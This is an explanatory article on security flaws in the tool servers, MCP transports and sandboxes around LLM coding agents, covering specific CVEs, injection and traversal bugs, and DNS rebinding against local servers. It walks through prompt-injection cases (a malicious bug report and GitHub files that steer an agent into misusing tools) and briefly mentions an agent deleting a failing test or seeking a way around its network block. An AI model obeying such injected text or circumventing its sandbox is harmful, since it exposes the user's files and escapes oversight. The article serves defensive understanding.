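# Security vulnerabilities in the tool connections and sandboxes of LLM agents

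## How AI agents reach tools and how they are contained

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools and act on the results. A tool is a function in ordinary software that might read a file, query a database, run a command or fetch a web page. The model only produces text, and the programs around it carry out the tool calls in that text. Like other software, these programs have bugs, and some bugs let an attacker read a developer's files or run commands on the developer's laptop, in some cases without involving the model.

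Academic research on agent security has mostly focused on problems other than tools and sandboxes. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of agents from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with the model's inputs, chiefly deceptive text. Only four papers (4.7%) dealt with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape. The review drew on academic databases, so it will have missed most of the vendor advisories that disclose such flaws, and practitioners probably know more about them than the count suggests.

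### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on her laptop. One such agent is OpenAI's Codex CLI, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes as a software agent that works on the user's own machine. The developer's agent also uses a tool server, a program that offers functions an agent can call. This server runs on the same laptop and has two functions. One fetches reports from the project's public bug tracker, where anyone can post, and the other searches the history of the source code. She types, "Find out why the date parser broke last week, and fix it."

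The agent program puts the developer's request into a prompt, together with the name, description and expected arguments of every available tool, and sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs in a remote data centre. The model returns text that is either an answer or a structured request to call a tool, such as the history search with "date parser" as the search term. No tool has run at this point. The agent program reads the request, applies any rules it has, perhaps asks the developer to confirm, and gives the call to its protocol client, which packs it into a message for the tool server.

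The tool server unpacks the message and runs the function. It starts Git, the program that keeps the record of changes, to search the history, and it opens a network connection to fetch a bug report. Both require system calls, which are requests to the operating system kernel, for example to open a file. The kernel checks whether the user account behind the request has permission. Here that account is the developer's own, so a program meant only to search one project's history can generally also read her login keys and every other project on the disk.

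The result returns along the same path, and the agent program adds it to the prompt. The model then reads the whole prompt again, including the stranger's bug report, and picks the next step. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call.

Trust changes hands at six points in this arrangement, counting the day the developer installed the tool server.

| Handover | What crosses | What has to be true for it to be safe |
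|---|---|---|
| Tool publisher to developer | The server program and its tool descriptions | The program does what its description promises, and no more |
| Bug tracker to model | A stranger's text, inside a tool result | The model treats the text as information and ignores any orders in it |
| Model to agent program | A tool name and arguments | The call serves the developer's request |
| Sender to tool server | A protocol message | The message comes from the developer's own agent |
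| Tool server to operating system | Commands and file paths | The arguments contain only what the function expects |
| Laptop to network | Outgoing requests | The developer would accept both the destination and the content |

### The Model Context Protocol

An agent program and a tool server need a common protocol to communicate. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, calls it the de facto standard (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). The MCP project reported in July that its main software libraries were approaching half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

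Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, which in the example is the coding agent's program. It decides which connections to allow, enforces security policy and obtains the user's consent. The host creates one client for each tool server, which communicates only with that server. The server provides the tools and can run on the laptop or on someone else's machine over the internet.

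In this design, the host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs, and servers should not be able to see into one another. This rule covers only messages, so it does not stop a local tool server running under the developer's account from opening the file where another server keeps its password. The Model Context Protocol also leaves each application free to use its language model as it likes, so whoever builds the host decides whether any program examines a tool call before the client sends it.

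Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard transports, or ways for protocol messages to travel. Messages mean the same on both, but the two expose a server differently. In Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the tool server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it, one per line, over the subprocess's standard input and output. In Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server is an independent process with a single web address. It receives each client message as a web request and can handle many clients at once.

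Over stdio, a server has little need to authenticate the caller, because the client that launched it holds the other end of the pipe. An HTTP server does need authentication, because anything that can reach its address can send it a message. On a laptop, that includes other programs and, if an attacker gets around the browser's usual protections, web pages. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises developers of local servers to use stdio, or else to require an authorization token or use a restricted channel. Stdio still carries a risk, because the client launches the server by running a command from a configuration file, and whoever writes that command chooses a program that runs with the client's privileges.

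The current revision of the Model Context Protocol specification is 2026-07-28. Each revision is named after the date of its last incompatible change. This one removed the opening handshake and sessions of earlier versions, so every request now carries its own protocol version and list of client capabilities. A request can also include the client's name, but the sender supplies it, so a server cannot rely on it for authentication. Clients and servers may support several revisions at once, so a defender has to check which one a server uses before applying advice about, for example, stolen session identifiers. The roadmap sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers also want to run HTTP over the stdio pipe, which would leave developers with one transport to maintain while still running the local server as a subprocess.

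### What a sandbox covers, and what it leaves out

A sandbox is an environment that limits what code started by an agent can read, change or contact. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the two options users had before Codex had a sandbox on Windows. They could approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, which used up the time the agent was supposed to save, or they could let it run everything unrestricted and give up oversight. A sandbox lets the agent work freely within set limits and ask for approval only when it needs to exceed them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default when Codex runs on a user's machine. Engineers build sandboxes from containers, user-space kernels or virtual machines, which isolate code to very different degrees.

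Claw Times, an online outlet summarising OpenAI's documentation for its agent-building kit, reports that the agent loop, model calls, tool-call routing and approvals run outside the sandbox, while file access, commands and package installation happen inside it. This split makes sense because code that could reach the approval logic could approve its own actions.

Tool servers often run outside the sandbox too. A stdio server is a subprocess of the client, so it starts wherever the client runs, and a sandbox around the agent's shell commands does not contain it. The MCP guidance recommends, but does not require, that clients launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges. A client can therefore conform to the standard while giving every server the full privileges of the user's account.

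In the running example, the command that runs the project's tests starts inside the sandbox, with no network access. To search the history, the agent sends a message to a process outside the sandbox that can open any file the developer can. Both actions appear on her screen as a line of tool activity, but even a flawless sandbox around the tests does not limit what the history search can do.

The laptop's controls have even less effect on a tool server that runs on another company's machine. OpenAI tells customers of its agent service that some tool connections start in the customer's environment and others in OpenAI's, so a firewall rule in the customer's network restricts only the connections that start there.

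### Infrastructure-level attacks

An infrastructure-level attack exploits a flaw in the software around the model, whether or not the model is deceived. Two better-known kinds of attack target the model itself. A jailbreak is a prompt, usually typed by the attacker, that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection places text in what a model reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions, and the victim is typically the user.

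One way to apply the definition is to ask whether the attack would still work if the model behaved the same way but the software had no bugs. If it would fail, it is infrastructure-level. Shen and colleagues describe two incidents that this test classifies differently. In the first, attackers put malicious files into public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer's AI assistant read one of these files and followed its instructions, using a second tool to send out data from private repositories. Every tool worked as designed, so the attack would have succeeded even without bugs and was not infrastructure-level.

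The second incident is catalogued as CVE-2025-6514. A CVE is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, which lets vendors and defenders be sure they are referring to the same flaw. CVSS is the standard score for a vulnerability's severity, from 0 to 10. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624*, for example, lists a score of 9.4 for a database tool server that gave its users no way to validate the host behind an incoming request.

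CVE-2025-6514 was a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a client package for connecting to remote MCP servers. During login, the server tells the client which web address to use for authorization. A malicious server could supply a crafted address that made the client run commands on the developer's machine. Shen and colleagues present both incidents as exploits of the "semantic attack surface", the text fields that a model reads. That description suits the GitHub theft but fits mcp-remote poorly, because ordinary client code handled the address and no model had to read it. The mcp-remote flaw fits better under command injection, which is a separate entry in their list of threats.

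The term "infrastructure-level" is best reserved for flaws in software that fails to make a check its function requires, with broad permissions treated as a condition that makes any attack worse. This boundary is debatable, since an assistant with access to private repositories while working on a public one arguably already had a flaw in its permissions. But counting every excessive permission as a flaw would make nearly all successful prompt injection infrastructure-level, and the term would stop being useful.

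Some attacks exploit both the model and the tool server. For example, an attacker posts a bug report instructing any agent that reads it to search the project's history for an odd string. The model complies, and the tool server inserts the search term directly into a command line. The system interprets part of the string as a second command and runs it under the developer's account. The attack would fail if the model ignored the instruction or if the server handled the search term safely.

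This case still counts as infrastructure-level, because a correct server would have searched for the odd string and found nothing. The label helps determine what to repair first. If the model learns to ignore this bug report, one route to the flaw closes, but the server can still be attacked through another model, a differently worded report, or a message sent to it directly. Making the server check its input before building a command, as Red Hat advises, closes all of these routes. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly criticises classifications by attack type because they do not show a designer which component is vulnerable, and so do not help in placing a defence.

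The mixed case also requires only mild deception. The model has to run a search, which is what the tool is for, rather than send out secrets or delete anything. A model trained to refuse harmful requests, or a content filter that looks for them, therefore has little to detect. Repairing the server does not prevent injection, however, and the next report can still steer the agent into misusing functions that work as designed.

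### Four attackers

Which handover matters most depends on who is attacking. A web page needs only a visitor. The developer opens it in her browser while the tool server is running, and a script on the page tries to send requests to the server's address on her laptop. The script deals with the tool server directly, so no model reads anything and the agent's own record of its run will contain no trace. A server that communicates only over stdio has no web address for the script to aim at. (A page that the agent itself fetches is a different matter. Its owner attacks through the text the model reads, like the author of a malicious bug report.)

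A tool publisher starts from a much stronger position, since the developer installs the publisher's code herself. The MCP guidance describes two forms of this attack, a malicious payload inside the server and a malicious startup command in the client's configuration. Neither needs a bug in the tool server. The weakness is in the host, which launches the program with full privileges or without showing the user the exact command. A publisher can also hide instructions for the model in a tool's description, a technique known as tool poisoning. The host's safeguards may also depend on the publisher's honesty. For example, Codex always asks for approval when a tool is labeled destructive, but that label comes from the tool itself. An attacker who runs only a remote server has fewer options, though in the mcp-remote case a single web address was enough.

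Attackers who control content that the agent reads have the least access but the widest choice of victims. They can post a bug report for free, without knowing who will read it. But the attack works only if the model turns the text into a tool call, which it may not do. Even then, the attacker can use only the functions the agent already has, unless one of the servers behind them contains a flaw.

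Finally, the agent can cause harm without any outsider involved. It may pursue the developer's goal by means she would never have allowed, such as deleting a file that makes the tests fail or looking for a way around the network block. Its intent is hard to judge from the outside. When a monitoring program on an employee's machine reports that Codex did something unusual, OpenAI's security staff, helped by an AI agent, check the logs to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that calls for a response. A sandbox has to contain the agent in all of these cases. The agent also has an advantage over a stranger who has only posted a bug report, because it can already run code inside the sandbox, read the error messages and try again.

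## Tool servers that act on unchecked input

In the developer's example, the history search has to turn the words "date parser" into a command that starts Git. Other tools turn an argument into the path of a file to open or the address of a web page to fetch. If the server does not check the argument, whoever influenced its text also influences what command the server runs, which file it opens or what request it sends.

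An argument often passes through more than one function before the server acts on it. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which presents a method for finding these flaws in MCP servers, describes arguments that go through parsing, validation, repackaging and several helper functions before they reach the sensitive operation. A programmer who writes the last function can easily assume that an earlier one checked the argument.

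### The check each flaw lacks

Command injection, the flaw behind the odd search string in the bug-report example, usually involves the shell, the program that interprets typed command lines. Some characters have a special meaning in the shell, such as ending one command and starting the next. If a server pastes an argument containing these characters into a command line, the shell can run part of the argument as a separate command. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cyanheads/Git-Mcp-Server package* describes this flaw in an independently published Git tool server, which built shell commands directly from unvalidated input.

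Argument injection works without a shell. Programs like Git accept options, which usually start with a hyphen and change what the program does. If the server expects a version name but passes Git an argument in the form of an option, Git applies it as an option.

Path traversal affects servers that should only access files inside one folder. The path passed as an argument leads outside that folder, either by going up to the parent folder or by following a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location.

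In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker exploits a tool that fetches whatever address it is given. The request comes from the server, so it can reach services that the attacker cannot contact directly, such as an internal database. On cloud machines, an obvious target is the metadata service, an internal address where a machine can look up information about itself and often get temporary credentials.

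| Flaw | Missing check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Does the argument stay separate from the command? | Start the program directly, with each argument as its own item, or call a library |
| Argument injection | Is the value the kind of thing the function expects? | Refuse values that look like options, and confirm that the value names something real |
| Path traversal | Does the final location lie inside the permitted folder? | Resolve the path completely, then compare it with the folder |
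| SSRF | May this server contact this destination? | Allow only listed destinations |

SQL injection has the same cause as command injection, with a database query in place of the command.

Some of these repairs are more dependable than others. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), another study of such flaws in tool servers, ranks parameterized invocation first. This method passes the argument through an interface that keeps it separate from the instruction, so no text in the argument can change the instruction. A list of permitted values works only if the list is correct, and a path check works only if it comes after every step that can alter the path. If a server checks a path and then follows a symbolic link, it opens a different location from the one it checked.

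### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic maintains mcp-server-git, an official tool server for Git. In 2025, researchers at the security company Cyata read its source code and found three flaws, which they describe in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*. Two arose because the server didn't check the same path argument, and the third because it didn't check the name of a version.

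CVE-2025-68145 involves a setting that users could choose at startup to restrict the server to one repository, Git's term for a project folder with its recorded history. Every later tool call included its own repository path, and the server used that path without checking it against the setting. According to GitLab's advisory database, the repaired server resolves both paths, following symbolic links, and runs the Git operation only if the requested path lies inside the permitted repository.

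Most of the server's functions worked only on existing repositories, which limited what an unchecked path could expose. CVE-2025-68143 bypassed that limit. The function that created repositories accepted any location, so it could turn any folder the server could reach into a repository, including one that held login keys. The ordinary Git functions could then read the folder's files into the model's context. The maintainers removed the function because, according to GitLab, they intended the server only for existing repositories.

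The third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, was in the functions that compare versions of the code and switch between them. Both took the name of a version from the tool call and passed it straight to Git. A value written as a command-line option could make Git overwrite another file with its output. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a two-part fix. The server now rejects any value that starts with a hyphen, and it uses Git to check that the value refers to a real version before running the command. The second check gives more protection because it limits the server to real versions and doesn't depend on someone having listed every bad value.

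Cyata also achieved code execution by combining the Git server with a second tool that could write files. Its first report to Anthropic, on 24 June 2025, covered the unchecked path and the creation of repositories, and the reviewers marked it "informative" the next day. A second report in July added the option flaw and the route to code execution. Anthropic accepted the report in September, and the three CVE numbers followed on 17 December.

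Later accounts differ on what kind of flaw CVE-2025-68144 was. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) classifies it as command injection and describes injected shell commands running with the server's privileges. The vendor's advisory, which NVD reproduces, classifies it as argument injection and gives overwritten files as the consequence. The code Cyata published supports the advisory, because it passes the value to Git as a separate argument without using a shell.

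The label matters because it affects the choice of repair. From this case, He and colleagues conclude that servers should avoid the shell and instead use library calls or start programs directly. That is sound advice against command injection, but a server could follow it fully and still have this flaw.

They also rate all three flaws Critical, which means a CVSS score of 9.0 or higher. But the advisory scores CVE-2025-68144 at 6.3 (Medium) under CVSS 4.0, and GitLab lists it at 7.1 (High) under CVSS 3.1. For the other two, *PYSEC-2026-1621* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026), both entries in the open vulnerability database OSV, give scores of 6.5 and 6.4 under CVSS 4.0.

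The same class of flaw soon turned up again in the same server. Its function for adding files to the next commit did not check that the files were inside the repository, so an agent could add a sensitive file from elsewhere and then publish it with the code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2630* (2026) attributes the flaw to a Git library that did not enforce the repository's boundary. The maintainers fixed it by calling the Git command line, which does enforce it. Preferring libraries to the command line therefore cannot replace checking each argument. Defenders who had installed the December repairs still needed version 2026.1.14.

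### What the vulnerability records show

He and colleagues included these three flaws in a wider set. They searched the CVE database for records that mentioned "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and were disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. The search returned 119 records, or 108 after they removed duplicates and invalid entries. They then dropped 72 in which "MCP" stood for something else, such as a chip package, 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing, and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

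Of the 24 flaws, 21 are rated Critical or High and 18 are traced to insufficient input validation. Command injection accounts for seven, path traversal for five and a broader category of remote code execution for four. Eleven of the flaws are in servers, eight in clients and five in software development kits (SDKs), the shared libraries that developers use to build servers and clients.

Clients and SDKs, like servers, are vulnerable to command injection and remote code execution. These flaws make up 8 of the 13 client and SDK entries in the paper's list, although its text associates clients and SDKs mainly with weak access control, exposed credentials, cross-site scripting and DNS rebinding, which lets a web page reach a local server. One of the eight is in Orval, a code generator that can produce MCP software. Orval copied a text field from an API description, a file that documents a web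 service, into the code it generated, so a malicious description could run code on the developer's machine without an agent calling a tool. Client developers therefore have to treat every outside file as untrusted, in addition to checking tool arguments.

The set has only 24 entries, and one does not belong. NVD's *CVE-2025-68205 Detail* describes a copy-and-paste error in a Linux sound driver whose name happens to end in "mcp". He and colleagues had two researchers review a sample of 30 records, but they drew the sample from the records they had excluded, so the review could not catch one they had wrongly kept. The share rated Critical or High also depends on the CVSS version. It falls from 87.5% to 75% if the three Git flaws count as Medium, as they do under CVSS 4.0.

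The dates are even less reliable. Twenty of the records give only a year, which the processing software converted to 1 January, and this explains why 14 flaws seem to cluster in January 2025. The set also covers only published flaws, so it misses those that developers fixed quietly, and a month with many records may reflect one researcher's activity. He and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the set a starting point.

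*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers a larger collection of 53 flaws in MCP servers, of which 27 are command injection and 9 are path traversal. Three others are SSRF, a type that He and colleagues do not list. Both collections support the claim that unchecked input is the main cause of disclosed flaws. Neither can be used to estimate what share of servers have such a flaw, because both include only servers that have one.

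### Tests of live servers and public code

Working alone in July 2026, Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and actively tested 414 of them (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). After manual review, he reported 68 vulnerabilities to maintainers. Nineteen are public, and he is withholding the other 49 to give maintainers time to fix them.

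In one public case, a document search tool put its search term into a database query unchecked. Padilla sent a harmless but malformed term and got a much larger response than normal, which indicated that the term had changed the query. In another case, a document-processing server had a tool that would fetch any address. He pointed it at the cloud metadata service, and the response took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. He did not retrieve any metadata, for ethical reasons, and treats the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the service. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect but weaker evidence that the service answered, because a connection attempt that timed out could take just as long. The maintainer restricted the tool to a list of approved destinations, which was the right repair whether or not the service had answered.

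One server can have several flaws, so the 68 reports do not mean that 68 of the 414 servers failed. Padilla's software also flagged possible command injection on 38 servers and possible SSRF on 29, but he has not yet measured how often these flags are correct. He found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard method of granting access. However, he tested only servers that required no authentication, so the figure cannot describe internet-facing servers in general. He also could not reach servers that use stdio, and he acknowledges that such local installations may be the majority.

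Source code offers another way to count. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers and reported that 7.2% contained general vulnerabilities. The percentage refers to a smaller group, because they first removed projects with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They then scanned the remaining 583 with SonarQube, a general-purpose code analyser, which found vulnerabilities in 42. The most common problem, in 3.6% of servers, was a password or access key in the published files. (A second figure in the study, 5.5% of servers with tool poisoning, comes from 73 servers that the team managed to scan with a different tool, so it represents about four servers.)

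Input validation problems appeared in only 0.2% of the 583 servers, or roughly one, and the study's eight categories do not include command injection or path traversal, the two classes that lead among disclosed flaws. The scanner probably accounts for much of this difference. *Unsafe by Flow* explains that general analysers recognise the entry points of ordinary web applications but often miss functions that a server registers as tools. An analyser that misses these functions cannot trace outside text from them to a shell. Hasan and colleagues also conclude that existing analysis tools reveal only part of the problem.

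More specialised scanners overreport flaws, or at least disagree with one another. *Rethinking MCP Security* ran eight of them on a large collection of working servers, and at least one scanner flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. That figure is not a reliable count of real flaws. No published scan yet gives a usable estimate of how many tool servers act on unchecked input.

### Are these just ordinary software bugs?

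Programmers have known about command injection and path traversal for decades, and standard fixes exist. He and colleagues note that none of the six flaws they examined closely required a new technique, and that attackers can exploit the server-side bugs without involving a language model. A sceptic could therefore argue that these flaws have little to do with agents, that the remedy is competent programming, and that agent security as a field has little to add.

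The objection is right about the bugs and mostly right about the repairs, but an agent changes who can supply a command's arguments. When a developer runs Git by hand, she types the options herself, under her own account. If one of them overwrites her file, she has made a mistake, but nobody has attacked her. A small program that passes her input to Git doesn't need to check it strictly, since she could run Git without the program. When a model chooses the arguments, any text it has read may have influenced them, including a stranger's bug report. A function that was safe when only its owner used it now takes input from people who have no account on the machine.

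This also changes where a check should go. The programmer of a public website knows that strangers will fill in the form, and puts validation behind it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an MCP system puts a model between the input and the tool, with weak validation at the model and none at the client. The argument then reaches the server from the user's own software, so it looks trustworthy. The tool's declared format may require only that the argument be text, so it offers little protection against an option or a path to someone else's files sent in place of a search term.

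The collection of 53 flaws fits this account. Forty take effect during a tool call, when the model normally fills in the arguments, and 13 take effect when the server registers its tools. The count of 40 indicates how many flaws a deceived model could reach, but it does not prove that a model has to be involved, because anyone who can send the server a message can supply the same arguments.

Agents also combine tools in ways that no programmer chose. In conventional software, the code fixes the order of operations and a reviewer can read it, but an agent chooses the order as it runs. Cyata achieved code execution by combining the Git server with a separate tool for writing files. A reviewer who looked only at the file-writing tool would have had no reason to object to it. Cyata therefore advises defenders to check which servers run together, which an advisory about a single package does not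 cover.

The standard repairs are still useful. A tool server can test whether a string names an existing version, or whether a path ends inside the permitted folder, and the result is the same whether the developer, an honest model or a deceived one wrote the string. Text that a model reads is harder to check because no simple rule separates information from instructions, so Huang and colleagues have reason to argue that traditional input validation is ineffective against manipulation through prompts. Rejecting tool arguments that match known attack patterns, which *VIPER-MCP* lists among possible additional measures, is less reliable than testing for valid values. A filter for special shell characters could have let through the option in CVE-2025-68144, which did not need any.

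Even when a server checks its input correctly, a deceived model can still misuse its functions by passing valid arguments. Some tools are designed to run any command they receive, so they have no invalid input to reject. Padilla counted 687 such tools among his 640 servers, judging by their names and descriptions, and reports that none required authentication. Protecting such a tool requires authenticating the caller and sandboxing the server.

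## DNS rebinding: how a web page can reach a local tool server

A developer may run a local tool server without authentication because she assumes only programs on her laptop can connect to it. But her web browser is one of those programs, and it runs code from every site she visits. Browsers normally keep that code from reading what local programs send back. DNS rebinding gets around this protection by changing the address behind a domain name, so the browser sends a web page's requests to a private machine.

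### The same-origin rule

Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs on the visitor's computer. The browser assigns each page an origin, which consists of the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number. Pages at http://pages.example:8000 and http://localhost:8000 have different origins because their host names differ.

Under the same-origin rule, a script can read replies from its own origin, but it can read a reply from another origin only if that reply permits it through a mechanism called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). The rule restricts sending less than reading. A script can send a simple request, such as a submitted form, to any origin, and the browser only withholds the reply. Other cross-origin requests need permission in advance, including those labelled as JSON, the data format of MCP messages, and those with non-standard headers.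 The browser first sends a preflight, a short request to check whether the server accepts such messages, and sends the real request only if the server does.

An origin does not include a network address. Computers connect to numeric addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into them. The address behind a name can change when a site moves to a new data centre or spreads its visitors over several machines. If the address were part of the origin, a page could lose access to its own site mid-visit. Whoever controls a domain name decides which address it points to, and DNS does not stop them from choosing the address of someone else's machine.

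### From the attacker's server to the laptop

Suppose the developer's tool server uses HTTP and listens on port 8000 at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself and which is normally named localhost. An attacker controls the domain pages.example and its DNS server. As Varonis' *Understanding and Defending Against the Model Context Protocol DNS Rebind Attack* explains, the attacker configures the DNS server to return different addresses at different times. In the timeline below, 203.0.113.10 is the attacker's machine, and the times are illustrative.

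| Time | What happens | Address behind pages.example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The developer opens http://pages.example:8000, and her browser loads the page from the attacker's machine | 203.0.113.10 |
| 1 second | The page's script starts and waits for the DNS answer, which the attacker gave a short lifetime, to expire | 203.0.113.10 |
| 60 seconds | The browser looks up the name again and gets a new answer | 127.0.0.1 |
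| 61 seconds | The script sends a request to http://pages.example:8000, which now goes to the tool server, and reads the reply | 127.0.0.1 |

The browser permits the last request because its scheme, name and port match those of the page. It sends no preflight and does not check CORS settings, since both apply only between different origins. Tightening the tool server's CORS settings therefore does not protect against rebinding. HTTPS would block the attack, because the tool server cannot present a valid certificate for pages.example, but a local server that uses plain HTTP lacks this protection.

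Once connected, the script can do whatever an MCP client can do. GCVE's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, compares the attacker's position to that of a locally running AI agent connected to the server. On the developer's laptop, the script could search the project's history and send the results to the attacker's machine. If the search also passes its argument to a command line unchecked, the script can supply a harmful argument directly, without first deceiving a model. Because no model is involved, a content filter on prompts or tool calls has nothing to examine.

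### Why listening on localhost is not authentication

When a server listens only on localhost, the operating system refuses connections from other machines. This does not stop rebinding, because the connection comes from the developer's own browser. The loopback address shows that the connection started on the same computer, but not which program opened it or whose instructions the program was following.

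The attack also works against servers elsewhere on a private network. An office firewall may block every connection from the internet, but a browser inside the office can still reach a tool server at, say, 192.168.1.20, and an attacker can point a domain name at that address as easily as at 127.0.0.1. A server that listens on all of a machine's network addresses is more exposed than one restricted to localhost, because other machines on the network can connect to it directly, in addition to web pages reaching it through the browser.

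DNS rebinding does not affect servers that communicate over stdio, because they have no network address and a browser cannot write to the pipe between server and client. But if a bridge program exposes a stdio server over HTTP, the bridge needs the same checks as any other HTTP server.

### What the Host, Origin and token checks stop

Every browser request has a Host header with the host name and port of the address the browser is opening, and a page's script cannot change it. In the rebinding attack, the header still contains pages.example even though the request arrives at 127.0.0.1. A local server that accepts only names such as localhost and 127.0.0.1 can therefore reject the request. For this reason, according to GCVE's *GHSA-89VP-X53W-74FX* (2026), which covers the official Rust kit, the Host check is enough to stop rebinding.

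Browsers also attach an Origin header to POST requests, which carry MCP messages. This header contains the origin of the page that sent the request, so here it too contains pages.example. The server has to compare it with a fixed list of permitted origins rather than with the Host header, because the two headers match in a rebinding attack.

An Origin check has a gap that a Host check doesn't. Browsers omit the Origin header from same-origin GET requests, which normally just fetch data, and programs other than browsers usually don't send the header. Servers therefore tend to accept requests without it. In older MCP transports, a rebound page could open a stream of messages by sending a GET request with no Origin header. The current revision removed that stream, and clients now send every message by POST.

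Checking the Host header and checking the Origin header also give different results against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an older attack that people easily confuse with rebinding. In CSRF, the script on pages.example sends its request directly to http://localhost:8000, without manipulating DNS. The browser treats the request as cross-origin, so the script cannot read the reply, and the attack succeeds only if the request itself does damage, for example by calling a tool that deletes a file. A Host check lets the request through because the Host header contains localhost, but an Origin check stops it because the Origin header contains pages.example.

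The format of MCP messages also provides some protection against CSRF. A browser sends a preflight request before any cross-origin request that has a JSON content type or the headers that the current MCP revision requires, such as the one that repeats the method name. A server loses this protection if it approves every preflight, or if it supports older clients by accepting messages without the JSON content type and required headers.

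A token is a long random string that the client must include with each request. It stops both attacks because the attacker's page does not have the string, and the browser does not attach it automatically when the client sends it in a dedicated header. A token also keeps out other programs on the laptop, which can forge the Host and Origin headers. However, a program running under the developer's account may be able to read the token from the file where the client stores it.

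| Check on the server | Page using DNS rebinding | Page using CSRF | Another program on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host header against a fixed list | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Origin header against a fixed list | Stops POST requests | Stops POST requests | Does not stop it |
| Token in a request header | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it unless the program can read the token |

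The Rust advisory states that a malicious site could send "authenticated requests" to the local server. This wording is misleading because the attacker's page has no token for the server, and the browser does not attach cookies saved for localhost to a request for pages.example. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0189* (2026) describes the same flaw without the word "authenticated", and the advisories for the TypeScript, Python and Go kits limit the problem to servers that run without authentication.

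### What the MCP specification requires

To protect against DNS rebinding, the Model Context Protocol specification requires every server that uses Streamable HTTP to validate the Origin header on all incoming connections. If the header is present and invalid, the server must refuse the request with HTTP status 403 (Forbidden). For the same reason, the specification recommends that local servers listen only on localhost and that all servers use proper authentication.

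The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already required checking the Origin header, and the November 2025 revision also included the rule about status 403. *Agentic Danger* (Regalado, 2025), written for the security company Straiker, had publicly described the attack on 22 May 2025, using the older MCP transport based on Server-Sent Events (SSE), a method of streaming messages from a web server.

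Tool server developers rarely implement the transport themselves. They usually use a software development kit (SDK), and the MCP project publishes official SDKs for the main programming languages. Whether a server follows the specification therefore depends largely on the SDK's defaults.

### The same gap in six official kits

Six official kits left servers open to rebinding unless the developer took steps to prevent it. The advisories for TypeScript and Python appeared on the same day, and those for the other four kits followed separately over almost eight months. These four came out after February 2026, when the set of 24 flaws collected by He and colleagues ends.

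| Kit | CVE | Published | Fixed in version | Before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | 2 December 2025 | 1.24.0 | Protection available but off |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | 2 December 2025 | 1.23.0 | Protection available but off |
| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | 1 April 2026 | 1.4.0 | Protection off by default |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568 | 7 April 2026 | 1.0.0 | No Origin check |
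| Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | 6 May 2026 | 1.4.0 | No Host check |
| Ruby | CVE-2026-63118 | 29 July 2026 | 0.23.0 | Neither header checked |

The TypeScript and Python kits had a setting that turned the protection on, but developers had to know about it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) therefore classifies the TypeScript flaw as an insecure default. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) classifies the Go flaw the same way but mentions no setting that developers could have turned on.

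Snyk's *DNS Rebinding Affecting mcp package, versions &lt;0.23.0* (2026) reports that the Ruby kit's transport checked the content type, session identifier and protocol version of requests but never read the Host or Origin header. It therefore checked that requests were well formed, but not where they came from. The session identifier could have hindered a CSRF attack, since the forging page cannot read the reply that contains it, but a rebound page can.

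By default, servers built with the official kits broke a mandatory rule of the MCP specification, which requires the Origin check on all connections, whether or not the server authenticates its callers. Nothing in a developer's own code would have shown the violation. One could still argue that the kits were not at fault, because a developer who followed the MCP guidance would have been safe. The advisories for TypeScript, Python and Go all note that this guidance already discouraged running HTTP servers locally without authentication, and they describe the exposure as occurring in "limited circumstances".

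The fixes do not protect every server. In Python, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026), the protection turns on automatically only when the developer uses the FastMCP interface and sets the host to 127.0.0.1 or localhost. A server that listens on all network addresses does not get this automatic protection, although a rebound page can reach it too. Developers who use the kit's lower-level components have to configure the protection themselves.

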